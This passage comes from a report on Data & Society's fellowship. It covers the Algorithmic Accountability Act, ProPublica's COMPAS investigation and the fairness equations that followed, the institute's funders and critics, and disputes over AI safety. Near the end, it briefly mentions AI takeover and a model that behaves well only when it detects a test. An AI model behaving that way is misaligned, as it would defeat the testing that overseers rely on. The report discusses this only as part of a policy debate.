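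She also had access to Clarke before her fellowship. Data & Society's *What Do We Know The Inability to Question Mark Zuckerberg in Congress* says she had advised the congresswoman since 2016. The fellowship more plausibly gave her time, research and an institution's name than access to Clarke.

The bill did not become law. The 2019 House version had 32 sponsors, all Democrats, and died after being referred to a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019). The party split lends some support to the objection that the institute's work serves one political side. Clarke, Wyden and Booker rewrote the bill in 2022 after talking to dozens of experts and groups, but that version also failed. The rewrite clarified which companies and algorithms the bill covered and what the reports should contain, according to the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke's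 *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022).

According to the Oxford page, the Act's language on impact assessments also went into a broader federal privacy bill in 2022. That bill never reached a vote of the full House. Impact assessments have been a standard tool of US regulation since an environmental law took effect in 1970, so a shared interest in them is weak evidence that the privacy bill borrowed from the Act.

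Wyden and Clarke reintroduced the bill in 2025, and AI for the People was among the groups that endorsed it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025). LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the House bill after its referral to a committee that September, and LegiScan lists none on the Senate version after its referral in June 2025. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

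### "Machine Bias" and the fellow who helped report it

"Machine Bias", which ProPublica published in May 2016, is probably the most influential piece of journalism by anyone in the fellowship. Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner investigated the COMPAS score, which courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Only 20 percent of those rated likely to commit a violent crime did so.

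For new crimes of any kind, the score was right about 61 percent of the time, but its mistakes differed between Black and white defendants. In the figures below, "higher risk" means a medium or high score.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those not charged again | 45% | 23% |
| Scored lower risk, among those charged again | 28% | 48% |
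| Charged again, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the middle two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that July with the kind of comparison in the last row. A judge who sees a higher-risk score wants to know how often people with such scores reoffend, and that rate was similar for Black and white defendants.

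Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides while the groups had different rates of new charges. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the figures in such a table are tied together by an equation:

false alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of a group who are charged again, v is the share of higher-risk scores that prove correct, and m is the share of people charged again who did not get a higher-risk score. For Black defendants, p was 51 percent, v was 63 percent and m was 28 percent, so the equation gives a false alarm rate of about 45 percent, as ProPublica found. If the score had worked equally well for white defendants, with the same v and m, their false alarm rate would have been about 27 percent because their p was only 39 percent, and most of the gap between the two groups would have remained.

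Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Neither proof shows that COMPAS was fair. Both take the rates of new charges as given, although those rates partly reflect where police make arrests.

Mattu's name on the story is a weak sign of the fellowship's influence. The story appeared during his fellowship year, but the project he had announced was about radio signals such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth and their use in tracking people and devices. Friedler and Angèle Christin, who worked on fairness and on algorithms in courts, were in his class, and the three may well have discussed the investigation. Still, it was a ProPublica project with three other authors, and ProPublica would almost certainly have published it without the institute. Influence in the other direction is easier to show, because Selbst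 and colleagues used the dispute over COMPAS as their example of the formalism trap.

Natasha Singer and Gideon Lichfield were established journalists before they became fellows. Singer already covered education and wrote a monthly technology column for The New York Times, so her 2017 reporting on Google's place in American classrooms could just as easily have come from her regular work as from her fellowship. Lichfield had worked at The Economist for years before joining Quartz, and he later edited MIT Technology Review and *Wired*. His fellowship project, using fiction to report on the future, bears a faint resemblance to *Make Shift*, a science fiction collection he edited in 2021. He now runs his own company, BlueDot Media.

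### Former staff in technology companies

The institute's influence on industry is harder to see because companies rarely publish how they make decisions. Of the former staff, Elish is a head of evaluations at Google DeepMind and Cristina López G. is a senior analyst at Graphika, which studies online networks, according to Data & Society. Among the affiliates, William Partin is a senior policy lead at YouTube, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who co-wrote *Assembling Accountability*, is a research scientist in safe and responsible AI at Intel Labs.

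These jobs show that companies want people with this background, but not whether an employee can delay a product or whether her colleagues follow her advice. Elish is known for the idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest an automated system takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, as a safety driver might after a self-driving car crashes. Her influence would be visible if DeepMind published a test built on that idea, or changed a product because of such a test, but her title alone doesn't show how much influence she has.

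People have also moved from industry into advocacy. Frank Torres was Microsoft's director of consumer affairs when he joined the 2015–16 class to work on data-driven discrimination. He is now a fellow at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups.

Outside reporters prompted the best-documented change in organizations' practices. In June 2022, Mattu and three colleagues at The Markup reported that the websites of 33 of the 100 leading US hospitals they tested had a Meta tracking tool that sent data to Facebook when someone tried to book an appointment. Several hospitals removed the tool after the reporters contacted them. The subject of Mattu's fellowship included how devices leak data and who exploits it, so this investigation was much closer to it than "Machine Bias" was. But he did the work six years after his fellowship, for a different employer,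 and his interest in the subject predated his time at the institute.

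## Who paid for the program, and what do critics say about its money and scope?

Microsoft paid for Data & Society's launch in 2013 and made its last grant in 2017. Since then the institute has relied mainly on foundation grants. The fellowship received only a small part of the money, so most criticism of the institute's donors and politics applies to the program indirectly, if at all.

### From Microsoft to the foundations

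Microsoft and Microsoft Research are the only 2013 entries in Data & Society's list of donors who gave more than $10,000. The Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Sloan and Open Society foundations joined the following year, and Microsoft appears again in 2014, 2016 and 2017. The list has no amounts. ProPublica's *Data & Society Research Institute*, which compiles the tax filings, shows about $1.4 million in contributions for the year to May 2014, but some of that may have come from the new foundations.

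No large technology company has appeared on the list under its own name since 2017, but a few later donors are close to the industry. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that gave in 2018, and the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab gave in 2024. Others, such as the Omidyar Network and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, spend fortunes their founders made from eBay and Craigslist.

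The institute still depends on a few donors. Three unnamed donors accounted for about 64 percent of its revenue in the year to May 2025, up from 46 percent the year before, according to Data & Society's *Financial Statements* (2026).

| Year to May | Revenue | Spending | Cost of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.4 million | $0.2 million | No fellows yet |
| 2018 | $7.2 million | $5.2 million | At most $240,000 (estimate) |
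| 2019 | $6.9 million | $5.7 million | $175,000 in stipends (estimate), plus project costs |
| 2023 | $5.9 million | $5.5 million | $52,500 |
| 2024 | $5.9 million | $5.9 million | $30,000 |
| 2025 | $6.6 million | $6.7 million | None recorded |

Data & Society planned to have 8 to 12 fellows in 2017–18, each receiving up to $30,000 in stipend and project money. They would have cost at most $240,000 to $360,000, or 5 to 7 percent of that year's spending. The class had only eight fellows, so the actual share was probably below 5 percent, and lower still if any of them came only one day a week. These estimates exclude staff time and office space.

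By the last class, the share was about 1 percent. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Data & Society's *Financial Statements* (2025). If the $52,500 went entirely to the two fellows of 2022–23, each received about $26,000, barely more than the stipend offered six years earlier. In May 2025 the institute held $322,750 that donors had reserved for a "Fellowship", up from about $100,000 a year before. It is unclear from the accounts whether this money is for reviving the program or for something else, such as postdoctoral positions.

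The institute may have paused applications in 2019 because it was short of money it could spend freely. It was not short of money overall. In the year to that May, its revenue exceeded its spending by $1.2 million, and it had $9.5 million in net assets. But donors often give for one project. The Hewlett Foundation's *Data & Society* records a grant of $600,000 over three years, awarded in July 2018, for the Media Manipulation Initiative. That is $200,000 a year for a single research program, nearly as much as the most that all eight fellows of 2017–18 could have cost.

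In *A Sociology of Dragons*, the interview by boyd and Doyuran, boyd called corporate funding "so much more flexible" than traditional philanthropy for taking chances on in-depth research. She regretted that the institute could no longer pay for as much of that research as it had at the start. She was talking about research, not fellows, but an open call for librarians, artists and reporters is also hard to fit into a project grant.

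### Microsoft employees among the fellows

The first four classes each had one current or recent Microsoft employee: Cossette, Torres, Van Hollebeke and Levins, in that order. Van Hollebeke's title was "privacy practitioner-in-residence", and Data & Society said Levins had spent more than 19 years in Microsoft's legal and corporate affairs department. Data & Society announced the fifth class in May 2018, after Microsoft's last grant, and it included nobody from the company.

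The timing is weak evidence that Microsoft's money bought places, though it looks suspicious. The four held 4 of the 43 places in those classes, or about 9 percent. If the institute had kept choosing Microsoft people at that rate, a class of seven would have had none about half the time. A simpler explanation for their presence is that the institute openly sought people from technology companies, and boyd, who had worked at Microsoft Research since 2009, would have known many at Microsoft. The selection process that Data & Society described in its 2017–18 call gave donors no role.

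boyd's own position was a closer tie than any of the fellows. The tax filings list her as president of the board until August 2022 and as a director until March 2023, while she worked for Microsoft. The institute paid her nothing. This link outlasted the company's grants by about five years, though a founder would have had influence over the institute whoever employed her.

The studies of Uber show that fellows and staff would criticize a technology company while Microsoft was a donor, but they don't show whether researchers spared Microsoft. A better test would be to compare how often the institute examined Microsoft's products with how often it examined those of similar companies.

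Data & Society responds in its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance*, which acknowledges the founding gift, the final grant and boyd's job, and describes a gift acceptance policy launched in January 2020. Staff look at a potential donor's ethics, the other groups it supports, its visible commitment to diversity and the conditions it attaches to the gift. The institute turns down donors whose reputation or actions clearly conflict with its values, or who might appear to influence its work. It also refuses anonymous donations but lets a donor it knows remain anonymous to the public, which is probably why its 2022 list includes an "Anonymous" donor.

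The policy came at least two years after Microsoft's final grant, so it didn't govern or end the company's gifts. It also leaves a gap around fellows' outside funding. In *Our Supporters*, Data & Society promises to protect the independence of researchers and fellows in their "individual funding relationships". This allowed fellows to bring their own grants, but the donor list doesn't show who else was paying them.

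### The argument about industry money

Other critics are concerned with AI ethics as a whole. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argued that technology companies use the field's main conference to certify their own commitment to ethics, and that their presence makes it harder to confront them there. Its main example is a 2021 paper reporting an audit of the software Pymetrics sells for screening job applicants. Pymetrics paid the university researchers, limited what they would examine and employed four of the paper's eight authors, including the company's chief executive. The audit found that the software met the 80 percent guideline on selection rates. The published paper disclosed these ties, but the reviewers, who read it without the authors' names, may not have known about them. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently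 audited".

Young and colleagues didn't accuse the researchers of inventing results. They drew on medicine, where reviews have found that company-funded trials can be rigorous and still favor the sponsor because of which results researchers publish and how they interpret them. Tobacco companies funded work on subjects such as heredity and cancer, and their lawyers then cited it to cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung disease. This kind of bias lies in the questions researchers leave out, so nobody can detect it by checking one paper. Young and colleagues wanted a registry of research funding across the field. They also wanted far more activists and advocates at the conference, perhaps a majority.

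They did not name Data & Society among the conference's sponsors or organizers, though the Ford and MacArthur foundations and Luminate have supported both the institute and the conference. A Meg Young, probably the same researcher, now leads the institute's project on assessing the effects of algorithms, according to Data & Society's *Annual Report* (2026). If she is the same person, at least one critic of corporate capture considers the institute independent enough to work there.

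*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem that would remain even without direct corporate grants. It cites the philosopher Lily Hu, who argues that tech ethics institutions depend on the industry's continuing moral failures. It also points out that a grant brings prestige as well as money, and acknowledges that the book itself began with a grant of just 9,000 Australian dollars. The book is about the field, not Data & Society in particular, but its point about prestige fits the fellowship well. A $25,000 stipend paid for little research time, while the title and contacts could help a fellow for years.

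*The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a post on CITP Blog, which is run by a Princeton technology policy center, found that Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all among the ten most frequent sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich commented that this was no evidence that the companies controlled research. Companies, universities and governments agree on many technical priorities, he wrote, and the conferences he had worked on could survive on registration fees. But he made an exception for research on power and sociotechnical systems, which is most of what Data & Society does. In that field, he thought academics must act as a counterweight to industry and keep corporate funders from steering the work.

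### The conservative criticism

Conservative critics object to the foundations instead. InfluenceWatch's *Data & Society*, a profile from the conservative Capital Research Center, describes the institute as a left-of-center group that promotes censorship and applies critical race theory to technology. It also cites a February 2022 article by the Media Research Center, another conservative group, with a headline about a "Tech Research Board Funded by Leftist Elites".

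The political label is largely fair. Janet Haven, the executive director, used to work at the Open Society Foundations. In its latest annual report, the institute says it aims to shift power away from "tech oligarchs" and to "build collective power for tech justice". Under its gift policy, it also asks about donors' commitment to diversity and equity, which favors donors who share its outlook. The policy addresses criticism of corporate money, but it also gives conservative critics some support. Still, a political leaning doesn't make the institute's research wrong, and InfluenceWatch doesn't identify any incorrect findings.

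The evidence on censorship is weaker. InfluenceWatch's footnote for its opening charge leads to a lecture about race and technology. A January 2017 blog post by Alice Marwick is better evidence. According to InfluenceWatch, she feared that defending free speech "above all other values" might help white nationalists, and thought the United States could benefit from the approaches of Canada and the United Kingdom. InfluenceWatch also cites Marwick and Becca Lewis's report on media manipulation as proof that the institute looks almost exclusively at misinformation from the far right.

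Marwick published both during her fellowship year, so this criticism is relevant to the program. Still, a fellow's blog post is not the institute's policy, and a study of far-right tactics doesn't have to give equal space to the left. In May 2022 Cindy Cohn, a longtime leader of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, joined the institute's board. Her organization is one of the best-known opponents of online censorship, so her appointment suggests that the institute doesn't want more of it.

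boyd has answered the general charge, though she didn't mention InfluenceWatch. She told Doyuran that a right to speak is different from a right to amplification. She also accused conservatives who complain about censorship of wanting to keep young people from LGBT content. Her second point is about her opponents' consistency and doesn't settle what platforms should remove. The first is a better defense of Marwick and Lewis, whose main concern was amplification.

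### Who could take part

The fellowship's weekly days in Manhattan, part-time pay and lack of visa support kept many people out. In boyd's view, gathering people and building networks was the best thing Data & Society did, more than publishing. If she is right, anyone who couldn't reach the office missed the most valuable part.

Data & Society paid its fellows much less than the Just Tech Fellowship, which the Social Science Research Council set up for people working on technology and social justice. Just Tech offers $250,000 over two years, or $125,000 a year. Data & Society paid $25,000 for two days a week over ten months, equivalent to $75,000 for a full-time year. About half of the $100,000 gap between $25,000 and $125,000 therefore comes from a lower rate of pay, and the other half from fewer working days.

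Small stipends could support more people, since the money for one Just Tech award would have covered ten stipends. Part-time terms also let reporters and company lawyers keep their jobs. But hardly anyone could live in New York on $25,000, and Microsoft can spare an employee for two days a week more easily than a small charity can. Even so, the fifth class included a restaurant workers' organizer and a Legal Aid attorney.

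By the time the institute dropped the requirement to work in Manhattan, it was accepting only faculty, which excluded most of the people who would have benefited. Faculty usually have a salary and are among the people who need a stipend least. The later program had a clearer purpose, especially once it took up race and technology, but it moved away from the practitioners and activists whom Young and colleagues wanted to bring into the field.

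### Which AI risks deserve attention

The institute also takes a side in a dispute over what "AI safety" should mean. In April 2024, Data & Society featured a letter that it and other organizations had sent to the US Secretary of Commerce. The organizations expected the National Institute of Standards and Technology to keep a broad view of safety that covered "the entire range of algorithmic harms". The letter's title called for "Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now". The institute's policy director, Brian Chen, also wrote an op-ed titled "The Siren Song of 'AI Safety'".

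In a CNN interview in May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said the prospect of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over was a greater threat to humanity's existence than the problems that concerned Timnit Gebru. Gebru, a computer scientist, had left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Hinton's comparison applies equally to Data & Society's work on discrimination, labor and privacy, though he was not talking about the organization.

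Part of the disagreement is about evidence. A biased risk score leaves records that reporters can check, and a court can stop using it after it has done harm. If people lost control of a much more capable system, they might not get a second chance, so it would be a mistake to wait for the same kind of proof. Both kinds of work require independent testing before release, but a test for unequal error rates would not reveal that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. The letter's wording could cover both concerns, because an AI takeover would also be an algorithmic harm. The remaining dispute is over which concern an agency with limited staff and money should address first.

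This criticism applies much more to the institute than to the fellowship. The dispute reached a wide public after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the program had only two fellows left. Earlier classes could have taken up the subject, since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year the first fellows arrived. But AI of any kind was a small part of the program before 2018.

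boyd has a different complaint, about scholars on her own side. In the interview, she said that many of her peers, including close friends, had embraced "just as much of a deterministic and inevitability logic" as the technology industry. Determinism here means the belief that a technology will have certain effects whatever people do with it. Her example was the bicycle, a classic case in science and technology studies. Early bicycles came in several competing forms, and riders and makers struggled over which would win, yet boyd said that the documentary *The Social Dilemma* treats the bicycle as if it could have had only one design. By the same reasoning, a critic who says AI is bound to destroy jobs makes the same mistake as an executive who says it is bound to make everyone rich.

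boyd didn't accuse Data & Society, and the institute says it also opposes "narratives of tech inevitability". Yet Haven writes at the start of its latest annual report that AI is reshaping public life "at a scale and speed that outpaces most people's ability to respond", which comes close to the habit boyd describes. boyd's objection would also apply to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is certain. It has less force against people who think one is likely but preventable, since they are asking others to change the outcome.
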